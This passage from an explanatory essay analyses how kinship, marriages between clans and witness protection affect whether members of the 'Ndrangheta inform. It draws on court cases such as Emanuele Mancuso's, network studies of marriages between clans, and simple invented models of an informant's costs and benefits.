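Relatives also share in the clan's gains and losses. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's magazine, the sociologist Paolo Campana writes that kin may have a stake in a criminal group's future and so want what it wants. A man in prison may have a son who expects to take over part of the business and a brother whose household lives on it. If his evidence destroys the clan, they lose their income, and some of them lose their freedom. The courts cause this harm by convicting the people he names, so it doesn't depend on the clan carrying out a threat of revenge.

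Reprisal depends on someone being willing to carry it out. Campana describes next of kin as hostages of the organisation and gives the example of Buscetta. Other mafiosi killed eight of his relatives in the early 1980s, although they had no role in the Mafia. Campana adds that a clan can find a member's relatives more easily if they are also the boss's relatives, since it already knows who they are and where they live. Recruiting men from the same area has a similar but weaker effect, so Cosa Nostra can threaten its members' families too.

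In a family clan, an uncle who punished his nephew by hurting the nephew's parents would be hurting his own brother, who may also be the partner he relies on most. He could more easily threaten the nephew himself or the family of the nephew's wife. This is only an argument about motives, and a boss who fears for his authority may hurt his brother anyway. But if the argument is right, fear of reprisals against relatives explains less of the difference between Calabria and Sicily than shared losses do.

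An informant must also cut himself off from most of the people he knows. For a member of the 'Ndrangheta, these include his relatives, which Catino and colleagues give as part of the reason so few members collaborate. The witness protection programme forbids contact with criminals, so a Calabrian whose brothers belong to the clan has to avoid them, while a Sicilian whose brothers are not mafiosi can in principle stay in touch with them.

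When a member collaborates with the state, his children lose their relatives too, though the choice wasn't theirs. Italy's national ombudsman for children, the Autorità garante per l'infanzia e l'adolescenza, notes in *Il futuro che vorrei* (2025) that people readily judge mafiosi who "repent" but never talk about what the choice does to their families, above all the children.

### When talking is worth it

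The earlier formula, p × H > G, combines everything a member could lose into H. Separating his own losses from his relatives' losses helps show what having relatives inside adds.

Let G be the years of prison he saves by talking. Let D be the danger and loss to himself, including the risk that someone kills him and the life he gives up, expressed as the number of years in prison that he would find equally bad. For each relative, let h be the harm that his evidence would cause, also in years, and let w be how much he cares about that relative, from 0 if he is indifferent to 1 if he minds the relative's years as much as his own. He informs if

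G > D + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

with one w × h for each relative. Exile and danger to himself belong in D, while prison, poverty and reprisals that fall on his relatives belong in h. What the relatives know about him does not appear in the formula, but it helps them guess his D and his w, and so guess what he will do.

In an invented case, a member can save himself 12 years in prison by talking (G = 12), and the danger and exile are as bad to him as 6 years in prison (D = 6). His evidence would add 10 years each to the sentences of his father, his brother and two cousins. He gives his father and brother a weight of 0.5 each and his cousins 0.125 each, so their extra years are as bad to him as 2 × 0.5 × 10 + 2 × 0.125 × 10 = 12.5 years of his own. The total harm from talking is 18.5, which is more than the 12 years he would save, so he stays silent. With no relatives at risk, the total would be only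 6, and he would talk.

Other combinations of relatives, with the same invented numbers, give these results:

| Relatives his evidence would harm | What they add | Total cost of talking | Does he talk to save 12 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Two cousins | 2.5 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Father | 5 | 11 | Yes, just |
| Father and one cousin | 6.25 | 12.25 | No, just |
| Father and brother | 10 | 16 | No |
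| Father, brother and two cousins | 12.5 | 18.5 | No |

A single distant relative matters little, but a large clan has many. In this example, five cousins would be enough to keep him silent even if he had no closer relatives inside.

Longer sentences do not always help the prosecutor. If parliament doubled every sentence, the man with a father, a brother and two cousins at risk would save 24 years instead of 12, but his relatives' years would count for 25 instead of 12.5. He would stay silent however often parliament repeated this, because his relatives' years already outweigh his own saving before he counts any danger to himself. The change would persuade the man with a father and one cousin at risk to talk, because he would save 24 years and his relatives' years would count for 18.5.

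Only the harm that a member's evidence adds for his relatives counts. If wiretaps are already enough to convict his father and brother, his evidence adds nothing to their sentences. Only the 2.5 for his cousins remains, so the total for talking is 8.5, and he talks. A prosecutor with good recordings therefore has a better chance of persuading him.

His expectations about his relatives matter in the same way. Suppose he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone else will give the prosecutor the same evidence anyway. His own statement then causes only 40 per cent of the harm, so his relatives add 5 instead of 12.5, his total loss from talking falls to 11, and he talks. He would talk at any chance above 52 per cent. He would also want to talk first, because evidence that the prosecutor already has may not earn him protection. Each man's silence rests partly on his belief that the others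 will stay silent, and men who grew up together have better grounds for that belief than men who met as adults. The relatives' knowledge of one another therefore helps keep them quiet, even though it gives none of them a separate reason to stay silent.

The weights in the example come from biology. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping relatives can spread if r × B > C, where B is the number of offspring the relative gains, C is the number the helper loses, and r is how closely the two are related. The value of r is 0.5 for a parent, child or full sibling and 0.125 for a first cousin. The member's decision has the same form. He stays silent if w × h, added up over all his relatives, is greater than G − D, which is what he gives up by staying silent. In the example, the sum is 12.5 and G − D is 6, so he stays silent.

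Hamilton's rule is about which genes spread over many generations, whatever the animals feel, while w describes one man's feelings about particular people. He may care more about his wife than about any cousin, though she is not a blood relative. He may also hate his brother, as the father in Sant'Eufemia perhaps did. His w for that brother could then be negative, and the brother's conviction would be a reason to talk.

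Nobody can measure the weights w, so anyone can pick values afterwards that fit whatever a man did. To test the rule, a researcher would have to fix the weights beforehand and compare defendants who had many close relatives on trial with defendants who had few.

### Emanuele Mancuso

Emanuele Mancuso's case shows how a family can, without killing anyone, make it harder for a member to talk. His family is based in Limbadi, in south-western Calabria, and his father is Pantaleone Mancuso, known as "the Engineer". According to I Calabresi (2022), a news site that interviewed him, he was the first person with that surname, one of the most powerful in the 'Ndrangheta, to become a collaborator. He began talking to magistrates on 18 June 2018, when he was about 30 and in custody. His daughter was born a week later. He says he collaborated so that she could grow up in a different environment from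 his own.

According to Catino and colleagues, his mother and the baby's mother then used the newborn as emotional leverage to stop him. An aunt appealed to his attachment to his parents, telling him that his mother was unwell because she knew she no longer had a son.

On 21 May 2019, eleven months after he began collaborating, Mancuso failed to turn up for questioning and retracted his statements. According to LaC News24's *Pressioni per far ritrattare il pentito Emanuele Mancuso*, prosecutors in Catanzaro blamed his relatives, alleging that they had exploited his bond with his daughter and offered him money. Il Vibonese's *Appello bis sulle pressioni a Emanuele Mancuso per non farlo collaborare* reports that the charge against his parents includes a threat to obstruct his meetings with his daughter. He later resumed collaborating.

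Italian judges have disagreed about how much of this was a crime. The first court sentenced his former partner to six years for inducing him not to testify, for coercion and for aiding criminals. An appeal court cut this to ten months for attempted coercion. The Court of Cassation then overturned part of that decision and ordered a new appeal, in which the prosecutor asked for four years for the former partner and, on a charge of coercion, two years each for Mancuso's parents. The parents' lawyers replied that the Court of Cassation had found no specific act of violence or threat against their son. The appeal judges had not yet ruled when the two news sites reported these requests.

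If the defence is right, the case illustrates exile more than reprisal, since his relatives would have nearly silenced him just by reminding him of the people he was losing. If the prosecution is right, they also made his daughter a hostage simply by controlling whether he could see her, although nobody proposed to hurt her.

Love for a relative can also be a reason to talk. When Mancuso started collaborating, he believed that talking would help his daughter, which makes her h negative in the formula. Once her mother sided with his family, talking could mean losing his daughter. Prosecutors say his relatives used this to put pressure on him.

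In 2022 he was free and had a job, but he saw his daughter for less than an hour a week, with social workers and his police escort present. A juvenile court had placed her in a residential home with her mother, at a protected address, and had limited both parents' rights. He told I Calabresi that he had seen more of his own father when his father was in prison. He also said he was wavering. He reasoned that the court had restricted his rights because of his conflict with the child's mother, so he could get his daughter back only by making peace with the mother, which would mean going back to his family and retracting his statements. This is one parent's account of a custody dispute, but it describes a loss from collaborating that a new name and a monthly allowance do not reduce.

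Investigators found messages on the phone of Mancuso's father in which the father, then a fugitive, told Mancuso's partner to secretly take a phone or SIM card to a meeting with Mancuso. Mancuso believes that she would then have joined him in the protection programme and sent his family their location so that they could ambush him. The messages are evidence of contact and of some plan involving a phone, but the ambush is his interpretation. If he is right, the rule that extends protection to the people who live with a collaborator can also give his clan a way to find him.

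Cases like this become public because the pressure failed or worked only briefly. When a family persuades a man to stay silent before he has told a prosecutor anything, he never becomes a collaborator and there is usually no trial. Nobody knows how many such men there are, so one well-documented case in which the pressure failed cannot show how often families succeed.

### Shared violence as another hostage

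Besides relatives, criminals can offer one another incriminating information as a hostage. If two men know about each other's murders, each can send the other to prison, so neither has much reason to start a quarrel. The economist Thomas Schelling and the sociologist Diego Gambetta both suggested that this might help criminals cooperate. Henry Farrell points out in Washington Monthly that the idea is hard to test, because active mafiosi are unlikely to tell an interviewer much.

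*Cooperation in criminal organizations* (Campana and Varese, 2013) used police recordings instead. One set came from a Camorra clan based about 50 kilometres north of Naples, with branches in Scotland and the Netherlands, and the other from a Russian mafia group that had moved from Moscow to Rome in the mid-1990s. Italian police had tapped the phones of the key figures in both groups for several months, and the prosecutors' files contained the transcripts. Campana and Varese counted 1,370 contacts among the clan's 51 core members and 295 among the Russian group's 22. The two groups have 1,275 and 231 possible pairs respectively, so the average was only slightly more than one contact per pair. Many pairs probably never spoke on a tapped line.

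They noted what the members discussed: running the group, acquiring resources such as clean bank accounts, providing protection, or investing in legal and illegal businesses. They also recorded which pairs had shared information about violent acts and which members were related. Kinship meant a blood tie to the boss in the clan, and a tie to any other member among the Russians.

The next step was to turn all this into matrices, square tables with a row and a column for each member. In the contact matrix, the cell where one man's row meets another's column holds the number of times they were in touch. The same cell in the violence matrix shows whether they had shared information about a violent act, and the kinship matrix records family ties in a similar way. A regression can then estimate how much more often two men were in touch if they had shared such information, holding kinship constant,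 and if they were relatives, holding shared information about violence constant.

The usual significance tests do not work on such a table because the cells are not independent. One talkative man raises the numbers in all 50 cells of his row. The researchers therefore used the Multivariate Quadratic Assignment Procedure. In its simplest form, the procedure shuffles the members' names in one matrix, so that each man's row and column move together, and runs the regression again. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces an effect as large as the real one.

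In the Camorra clan, two members were in touch more often when both were close relatives of the boss. Extended kinship also seemed to matter somewhat among the Russians. But in both groups, shared information about violence had a stronger effect than kinship. This effect extended to tasks that need no violence, such as finding clean bank accounts, and to tasks that violence could ruin, such as laundering money in a new place. Campana and Varese conclude that criminals tend to use mechanisms other than kinship when they have them. The clan's boss had apparently reached a similar conclusion. When his men carried out a murder, he told them all to shoot at the same time and to fire at least once each.

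There are several reasons for caution about this result. Men who often talk to each other have more chances to mention a shooting, and a boss may tell his closest associates about one because he already works with them. Looking separately at tasks without violence does not remove this problem. The phone taps may also miss a lot of cooperation between relatives, since brothers can talk at home. And a measure based on ties to the boss does not count the kinship between two cousins who are not related to him.

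Contact between members is also different from silence in front of a prosecutor. Campana notes that a murder is compromising only because the state punishes it, so the state can make knowledge of it less valuable by offering a plea bargain, as Italy does with collaborators. Once a man has decided to confess, his accomplices can no longer threaten him with what they know. Campana sees witness protection as a similar way of making relatives less useful as hostages, though it cannot help those whom the man's evidence would send to prison. Kinship may do more than shared violence to hold a group together after an arrest, even if shared violence does more from day to day. Campana and Varese's recordings cannot settle this, because the members they recorded did not know that the police were listening.

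Shared violence can still keep a man silent if the police have never connected him with it. In the invented example, the member with no relatives at risk talks because it saves him 12 years in prison, and the drawbacks are equivalent to only 6. If he has also committed a murder that prosecutors don't know about, the law requires him to disclose it when he talks, and even a reduced sentence might add 8 years. His saving then falls to 4 years, which is less than 6, so he stays silent even though he has no relatives at risk.

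### Kinship in three 'Ndrangheta investigations

Neither of the groups that Campana and Varese studied was Calabrian, but Paternoster's thesis covers the 'Ndrangheta itself, using three police investigations. Her analysis of leaders and ordinary members includes 283 people from Crimine, which centred on Calabria, 235 from Infinito in Lombardy, and 208 from Minotauro in Piedmont.

She counted meetings as well as phone calls, which makes her less likely to miss brothers who talk face to face. This also matters for 'Ndrangheta bosses, who avoid the phone and prefer to meet in public places, according to a 2019 study by Calderoni and Superchi that she cites. To estimate the effect of kinship, she used the same shuffling method as Campana and Varese, with 5,000 shuffles and a type of regression designed for counts. The regression gives each effect as a ratio, so a ratio of 1.5 for kinship would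 mean that relatives met or called each other 50 per cent more often than otherwise similar pairs.

Paternoster found strong collaboration between *locali*, with leaders as the main intermediaries. Kinship encouraged cooperation inside a *locale* but had only some indirect influence on cooperation between *locali*. This fits the idea that kinship works mainly through close knowledge and shared losses, because a relative from another *locale* is less likely to have watched a man grow up or to depend on the same business for income. But she compared kinship with leadership and shared membership, so her results do not show whether shared violence would also outweigh kinship in Calabria. She too was measuring cooperation between men who were not in custody.

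Her literature review includes two studies that are closer to the question of betrayal. Berlusconi (2021) examined a drug-trafficking network before and after police arrested its key players, and found that relatives were more likely to work together in every phase of the investigation, including after the arrests. Mastrobuoni and Patacchini (2012) studied the American Cosa Nostra and concluded that family ties lower the risk of defection. Both results fit the idea that kinship matters most when members are under pressure, though neither study is about Calabrians deciding whether to testify.

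Other researchers doubt that blood ties matter so much. Paternoster cites the sociologist Pino Arlacchi, who wrote in 1986 that relatives and brothers in Cosa Nostra groups were more often in conflict than in solidarity. But Cosa Nostra restricts the recruitment of relatives partly for this reason, so his evidence may not apply to the 'Ndrangheta, which grows out of families.

Paoli's objection is harder to dismiss because she has studied the 'Ndrangheta directly. In her view, the artificial brotherhood that members create through ritual holds a clan together more than blood ties do. Paternoster's results partly test this. Men in the same *locale* have normally gone through the same ceremonies, so if only ritual mattered, relatives should cooperate no more than anyone else. Relatives did cooperate more, but they are also more likely to live close together and work in the same business, so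 some of their extra meetings and calls may reflect convenience more than trust.

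## How marriages extend trust between clans

Blood ties hold one household together, but a clan that trades in cocaine also needs partners from other households. Sergi (2023), in *'Ndrangheta, local roots and global opportunities*, describes Operation Eureka, in which ten countries cooperated and police arrested 108 people in Italy, 30 in Germany and 13 in Belgium in May 2023. Few families have enough sons and nephews to run a business that size. But a clan's older men have not watched a partner from another family grow up, and he can cheat them without harming anyone he loves.

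A marriage between two clans gives them relatives in common. Paoli writes that clans encourage first cousins to marry to strengthen their own core, and use other marriages to cement alliances with neighbouring groups.

### Hostages on both sides

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggested that governments that can't rely on trust or a court might learn from the underworld and from ancient despots. He noted that the ancients exchanged hostages and drank wine from the same glass to show that nobody had poisoned it. When he recalled this passage in 1993, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he added marriage to the examples, writing that ancient enemies "married their sons and daughters".

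Campana notes in his RCMP article that mafiosi seldom lock up a hostage, because knowing where a man's relatives live is enough. An arranged marriage is closer to the ancient practice of giving hostages, since by custom a Calabrian bride went to live with her husband's family, and her parents then had a daughter in the other clan's house. The groom's parents send nobody away, but a break between the clans would divide their son's household and their grandchildren's relatives.

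A marriage between clans can change whether a boss cheats. Suppose, as an invented example, that the boss of one clan owes another clan for a shipment. Keeping the money is worth 10 to him and the business he would lose by cheating is worth 4, so he keeps the money. Now suppose his daughter has married the other boss's son and they have two children. The daughter and each child would lose 8 if the clans broke with each other. If he gives his daughter's loss a weight of 0.5 and each grandchild's a weight of 0.25, as in Hamilton's rule, the break adds 0.5 × 8 + 2 × 0.25 × 8 = 8 to his own loss. He would now lose 12 by cheating, so he pays. The other boss would reach the same total by counting his son and the same two grandchildren.

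The two bosses are still not blood relatives, but they share descendants. That tie weakens with time, since a great-grandchild has a weight of only 0.125. Clans can renew it with another wedding. According to the Polizia di Stato, Italy's state police, Giuseppe Pelle, a boss from San Luca in eastern Calabria, married a daughter of the Barbaro family of nearby Platì. In August 2009 his daughter married a Barbaro too.

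Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reports that about 2,000 people attended that wedding. During the reception, the clans chose Domenico Oppedisano, aged 80, as head of the Crimine, while hidden police cameras filmed them. A large wedding gives bosses an innocent reason to meet. It also makes the alliance public, which matters because, as Schelling stresses, a commitment works only if others know about it.

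The arrangement fails if the man who gives the hostage cares less than the other side thinks. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells the story of John Marshal, an English nobleman who gave his young son William to King Stephen as a hostage and then broke their agreement. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen spared William. In the invented example, if the boss cares half as much about his daughter and grandchildren, the marriage adds only 4 to what he loses by cheating, for a total of 8, so he keeps the money. The other clan can't be sure of his feelings beforehand.

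The groom's father would probably share Stephen's reluctance, since he can hardly threaten the mother of his grandchildren. So a marriage between clans, like kinship within one, probably builds trust less through threats than through the losses both sides would share.

The people who marry may have little say. Catino and colleagues (2026) describe a thirteen-year-old girl from the Coluccio family whose parents forced her in 2014 to become engaged to a member of the Commisso family, to gain access to the Commissos' drug business. Catino and colleagues also cite research on legal businesses showing that a family firm's share price tends to rise when a family member announces a marriage into a prominent business or political family. Investors evidently expect such marriages to be useful even where business partners can sue each other.

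### Counting the marriages

Until recently the evidence for strategic marriages consisted mostly of anecdotes and a few case studies. In *The network of interfamily marriages in 'Ndrangheta*, Catino, Rocchi and Vittucci Marzetti (2022) used biographical information on more than 4,600 members for the first large-scale analysis of marriages between families. They found that the network had no single centre but several close-knit groups of clans, each centred on powerful, well-connected families. They concluded that the marriages were "possibly" the result of family strategies.

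In *Marrying for power*, Catino and colleagues used the same records to ask which clans are best connected and which marriages hold the network together. Because the two studies share data, the second can't independently confirm the first.

The researchers built the records from 40 investigations of the 'Ndrangheta in Calabria, drawn at random from 192 that Italy's anti-mafia investigation agency, the Direzione Investigativa Antimafia, mentioned in reports between 2007 and 2016. Prosecutors in Reggio Calabria led 25 of the 40 and prosecutors in Catanzaro led 15, roughly in line with each office's share. The researchers searched some 50,000 pages of arrest orders, indictments and reports for ten Italian words for family members, and added family trees from sealed court documents. The records cover more than 4,500 people whom investigators had at least suspected of links to the 'Ndrangheta.

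These people had 1,062 marriages. The network leaves out the 59 in which both spouses came from the same clan. Of the other 1,003, it includes the 906 that belong to one connected group of 623 clans, where a chain of marriages links every clan to every other. Some pairs of clans had married more than once, so the 906 marriages make 770 alliances.

The researchers treated everyone who inherited the same surname from their father as one clan. This is a reasonable shortcut in an organisation of families, but some clans consist of two families. For example, the researchers' list of powerful clans had a single entry for the Barbaro and the Papalia, which they had to split. A marriage between a Barbaro and a Papalia would therefore count as an alliance between clans, even if the two families already worked as one clan.

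Identifying clans by surname also hides marriages between cousins. Only 5.6 per cent of the recorded marriages were within a clan, which seems low if clans encourage cousins to marry, as Paoli says. But of a man's four kinds of first cousin, normally only his father's brother's children have his surname. If he marries his mother's brother's daughter, the marriage counts as an alliance between two clans.

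Families also differ widely in how often they marry within the family. One in four Barbaro marriages was of this kind, while the researchers found none among the Papalia. The rate was 11.2 per cent for powerful clans and 4.3 per cent for the others. Marrying within the clan keeps property and secrets inside it but brings in no new partner, so a clan with many children can marry some within the clan and others outside it.

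### Which clans are best connected

The researchers took their list of powerful clans from an investigative television programme, La C Play, and checked it against the anti-mafia agency's reports. After they split the double entries, the list had 22 names, 17 of which appear in the network. They compared these 17 with the other 606 clans on four measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Powerful clans | Other clans |
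|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Share of all other clans that the clan has married into | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Closeness | One divided by the average number of steps to every other clan | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest routes between other clans that pass through this one | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Eigenvector | Alliances, with more credit for well-connected partners; the top clan scores 1 | 0.157 | 0.027 |

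On average, a powerful clan had marriage alliances with seven or eight others, and an ordinary clan with two or three. More than half of all clans had only one or two. The difference in closeness matters less than it seems to, since a powerful clan was roughly 5.6 marriages away from the average other clan, compared with 6.5 for an ordinary clan. Betweenness measures how often a clan is on the shortest route between two others, where it can pass on messages, settle quarrels or take a commission.

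The eigenvector score takes account of whom a clan marries. One way to calculate it is to give every clan one point, then repeatedly replace each clan's points with the sum of its allies' points. Dividing all the totals by the largest after each round keeps them from growing indefinitely. After many rounds the scores stop changing, and a clan with three well-connected allies scores well above a clan with three poorly connected ones.

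To check whether the differences were due to chance, the researchers shuffled the label "powerful" among the 623 clans 5,000 times. Fewer than one shuffle in a thousand produced gaps as large as the real ones on any of the four measures.

The test rules out chance, but it doesn't explain why powerful clans have more alliances. Paoli's smallest clans had five to ten men and her largest more than 200, and a clan with more children will arrange more weddings whatever its strategy. Police also investigate powerful clans more closely and so record more of their relatives. The researchers acknowledge that this attention may inflate some clans' scores, though they point to simulations in which rankings by degree and betweenness changed little when many minor clans were missing. But the network also lacks five powerful clans, including the Pesce and the Libri, and leaving out a major clan can distort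 the routes between many others.

### Removing marriages

A clan can be prominent without holding the network together. To find out which marriages hold it together, the researchers sorted the 770 alliances into those that involve at least one powerful clan and those between two ordinary clans. They simulated deleting alliances at random, running each version 100 times.

Reachability here is the share of all pairs of clans that a chain of marriages still connects. If ten clans are all connected, all 45 possible pairs count. If the network breaks into a group of six and a group of four, only 15 + 6 = 21 pairs count, and reachability falls to 47 per cent.

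The researchers report that removing half of the ordinary alliances cut reachability by 40 per cent, while removing half of the powerful clans' alliances cut it by 15 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the first simulation removed roughly five times as many marriages. With seven or eight alliances each, the 17 powerful clans can have taken part in only about 130 of the 770. Half of those is about 65, while half of the ordinary alliances is about 320.

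The researchers also made a fairer comparison by deleting equal numbers of each kind. The first 100 deletions did twice as much damage when they removed ordinary alliances.

The 40 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' definition. Removing about 320 alliances leaves about 450 to connect 623 clans. Each alliance can join at most two separate groups into one, so the network must now have at least 170 or so groups, the largest with no more than about 450 clans. At most a little over half of all pairs of clans could still be connected, a fall of at least 47 per cent. The 40 per cent may instead describe the size of the largest connected group, which the researchers also tracked. Either way, the equal deletions support their conclusion that ordinary marriages matter more than a clan's fame would suggest.

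This is probably because powerful clans have spare connections. If a clan with eight alliances loses one, its members can still reach the same families through the other seven. A small clan may have only one marriage linking it, and perhaps several of its neighbours, to everyone else. The typical alliance with a powerful clan lies on more of the shortest routes than the typical ordinary alliance, but the most important link in the network, which carries 8 per cent of those routes, joins two ordinary clans.

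Catino and colleagues compare marriages between 'Ndrangheta clans with those of the Medici in fifteenth-century Florence, who married into noble families and encouraged lower-ranking allies to marry one another. The researchers suspect that the powerful Calabrian clans at least tacitly approve of marriages among small ones, but the records don't show who arranged them.

According to *Marriages between mafia clans* (2026), a University of Milano-Bicocca press release about the study, the results suggest that targeting alliances between less powerful clans could fragment the network faster than targeting central clans. It is hard to see how police would do this, because arresting a husband leaves his children related to both clans. The researchers also simulated removing alliances one at a time, not whole clans, whereas a large operation against a powerful clan could disrupt all seven or eight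 of its alliances at once.

### Brides given and received

If women are the hostages, a powerful clan might take daughters from weaker clans and give few in return. Catino and colleagues tested this using each clan's share of brides, which is the number of women who marry into the clan divided by the total who marry in or out. A clan that receives six brides and gives four has a share of 0.6.

The average was 0.559 for powerful clans and 0.437 for the others. The gap of 0.122 could easily be chance, because shuffling the labels produced one at least as large in 22.5 per cent of cases. With only 17 powerful clans, the true difference could be zero or more than twice the measured one.

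The researchers found that the best-connected clans received slightly more brides than they gave, about 55 to 60 per cent of those exchanged. Clans that only gave or only received brides were poorly connected. The researchers see this as a balance between strengthening the family and making allies outside it.

Much of the pattern may be arithmetic. A clan with one marriage can only have a share of 0 or 100 per cent, so it is always both extreme and poorly connected. The researchers repeated the test without clans that had only one ally, and the peak remained. But a clan needs at least five marriages to have a share of 60 per cent (three brides received and two given), and at least seven to have a share between 50 and 60 per cent. Dropping clans with one ally doesn't change the fact that clans in the favoured range must have many marriages.

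In the published counts, the 906 marriages form 851 links from a bride's clan to her husband's. Since these links join only 770 pairs of clans, 81 pairs, or about one in ten, must have exchanged brides in both directions. In the rest, all the brides went the same way. If clans depended mainly on holding each other's daughters, two-way exchanges ought to be more common. However, the records are incomplete, and many of the clans had few daughters to give. Shared grandchildren also give both families something to lose, even when the brides go only one way.

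### Marriage and silence

Marriages between clans should also give members more to lose by informing. A man whose sister has married into another clan would have to disclose her husband's crimes too, so she could lose her husband as well as a brother.

Catino and colleagues measured who married whom. They didn't count informants or show whether two clans trusted each other more after a wedding. Clans that already do business together may be more likely to arrange marriages. The researchers also analyzed marriages from several decades together, so an alliance from the 1970s counts as much as one from 2010, even if the families in the older one have hardly spoken since.

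Marriages may also bring bosses together without making their men work together day to day, which would fit Paternoster's finding that kinship had only an indirect effect between *locali*.

A direct test would compare each clan's number of informants with its number of alliances, adjusting for how many of its members had faced long sentences. The Mancuso are one of the 17 powerful clans, and Emanuele Mancuso began informing in 2018, two years after the researchers' sample ends.

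## When family ties fail to keep members silent

Roberto Di Bella became president of the juvenile court in Reggio Calabria in 2011. According to the Irish Examiner's *Italy passes law allowing mafia children to get new life*, mothers from 'Ndrangheta families, including wives of powerful bosses, secretly asked him to send their sons away from Calabria. They feared the boys would otherwise end up in prison or dead. Attachment to relatives usually keeps people in a clan silent, but it led these women to seek help from the state.

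In the earlier formula, a member has less to lose by talking if the evidence would rescue their child, as was the case for Emanuele Mancuso and his daughter when he began collaborating.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a mother could save herself 4 years in prison by talking. To her, the danger and exile would be as bad as 6 years in prison, and the extra sentences for her father and brother as bad as 5 years each. The total harm of 16 years outweighs the 4 she would save, so she stays silent. Now suppose she has three children and believes that growing up in the clan would be as bad for each of them as 10 years in prison. If she counts harm to each child half as much as harm to herself, getting them out is worth 3 × 0.5 × 10 = 15 years to her. Talking now gains her 19 years against 16 years of harm, so she talks.

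Her relatives can reverse this by keeping the children. If she leaves and the children stay with their grandparents, testifying no longer gets them out. Her loss from testifying goes back up to 16, not counting the pain of separation. The more she loves her children, the more her decision depends on who has them.

### Garofalo, Cacciola and Pesce

Lea Garofalo came from a 'Ndrangheta family, and her partner, Carlo Cosco, trafficked cocaine. She decided to leave him after he went to prison in 1996, according to Pavone's case summary in a United Nations database, *Cass, 18 December 2014, n 1435/2014 (Lea Garofalo case)*. Several years later she told the authorities about his drug trafficking, a murder she said he had committed with his brother, and a war between two 'Ndrangheta families. She and their daughter Denise entered witness protection but left it in 2006. In November 2009 Cosco persuaded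 them to come to Milan, supposedly to discuss Denise's university education, and he and his accomplices killed Garofalo.

In March 2012 the trial court sentenced Cosco, his brothers Vito and Giuseppe, and three accomplices to life in prison, and took away Cosco's parental authority. The main prosecution witness was his daughter Denise, then 20, according to an article in the press archive messinaantiusura.it (2012). The murder of her mother had led her to testify against her father and two uncles.

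One of the accomplices, Carmine Venturino, was Denise's former boyfriend. UPI (2013), an American news agency, reports that an appeal court reduced his sentence to 25 years because he had cooperated, and upheld four of the life sentences. The Court of Cassation made those five convictions final in December 2014, and Blitz Quotidiano does not list Giuseppe Cosco among the five. Venturino was not one of the Cosco brothers, which fits the view that relatives are less likely to inform, though this is only one case.

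Maria Concetta Cacciola, from Rosarno on Calabria's west coast, gave evidence to the state and fled to northern Italy. The Independent reports that judges later found her children had been "used by grandparents as an instrument of blackmail" to make her come home. She went back, and in August 2011 she killed herself in her parents' house. According to messinaantiusura.it (2012), she had suffered beatings, one of which broke a rib. Prosecutors accused her parents and her brother Giuseppe of driving her to suicide. Giuseppe hid for two months before police arrested him near Milan in April 2012. The juvenile court in Reggio Calabria removed her children from the family, and higher judges upheld its decision.

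Giuseppina Pesce belonged to the Pesce clan, also from Rosarno and one of the most powerful in the area. Like Mancuso, she withdrew her evidence but later resumed cooperating. In the All Inside trial, she described how the clan profited from earthmoving contracts on the motorway and extorted money from the town's shops and businesses, Blitz Quotidiano reports. The appeal, which had 58 defendants, ended in March 2017, and messinaantiusura.it (2017) called her statements devastating because she had been an insider.

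Cases like these reach the newspapers because they end in a death or a large trial, so we can't tell from them how often mothers inform or how often their families stop them. At the end of 2024, according to the Ministero dell'Interno, 7 of the 126 'Ndrangheta collaborators and 2 of the 143 from Cosa Nostra were women. If the nine women had been spread at random among the 269 collaborators, at least seven would have been from the 'Ndrangheta about 6 per cent of the time. The 'Ndrangheta's higher share of women may reflect a real difference, but the numbers are small.

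A likely reason for a difference is that a Calabrian woman can grow up in the house from which her father and brothers run the clan, while Cosa Nostra forbids its members to tell relatives anything. The count of seven also understates women's contribution, because it would have left out Garofalo and Cacciola, whom the state classed as witnesses of justice.

### Protecting the relatives

The state can weaken the clan's hold on an informant by moving the informant's family too. At the end of 2024, Italy was protecting 2,134 relatives of its 707 collaborators, about three each, and 195 relatives of its 54 witnesses. About four in ten of all these relatives, 922 people, were minors.

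These relatives suffer some of the consequences of a decision they did not make. The ministry's psychologists say the first months away from home are the hardest. They describe children with "uprooting" syndromes, and many of the children speak only dialect, which makes it hard to settle elsewhere. In 2024 the psychologists held 94 meetings with adult relatives of collaborators, 77 of them with women. Only 14 collaborators and 40 of their relatives found work that year. According to the ministry, however, all the children attend compulsory school, and many play sports and mix normally with others their age.

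New legal names remain rare. The commission that runs the programme authorised only 17 changes in 2024, though it has proposed giving a new name to almost anyone who asks on leaving protection. It has also stopped taking new names away from people who break the rules. Doing so had also restored the old names of the collaborator's spouse and children, exposing relatives who had often done nothing wrong.

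The programme also depends on trust between the state and the collaborator. He has to talk within 180 days, while the state fulfils its promises over several years. A prisoner therefore has to judge whether officials will still protect him once they have his statements.

A collaborator has some leverage because prosecutors need him more than once. In 2024 the protection service arranged about 4,700 appearances by collaborators, 1,916 in courtrooms and 2,758 by video, an average of six or seven each. The state also has reason to protect its reputation, since potential informants can see how it treats existing ones.

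The events of 2024 may not have reassured them. The commission decided to end protection for 207 collaborators, about a quarter of those in the programme at the start of the year. It expelled 48 of them for breaches such as revealing where they lived or contacting people they had promised to avoid. It has to punish such breaches because a collaborator who gives away his address also endangers his family and the officers who guard him. But most of the 207 had broken no rule. The number of collaborators in the programme fell by only 86 over the year, so some of the decisions may not have taken effect by December.

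Money causes disputes too. A collaborator who leaves the programme usually receives a lump sum to start a new life, but many owe the state taxes, fines or court costs. The commission used to make debtors agree to a repayment plan before it paid them, but administrative judges ruled that it had no power to do this. Since June 2025 it has instead warned people entering the programme that the tax agency can seize the lump sum if they still have debts when they leave. The commission has proposed cancelling what collaborators owe for their trials and their keep in prison, but parliament would have to change the law.

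Collaborators can challenge the commission's decisions in court. In 2024, they and protected witnesses brought 74 cases before the regional administrative court in Rome, and about three-quarters of the judgments that year favoured the ministry. Access to a judge makes the state's promise more credible than a clan's, but it doesn't guarantee protection for life.

### Taking children out of the clan

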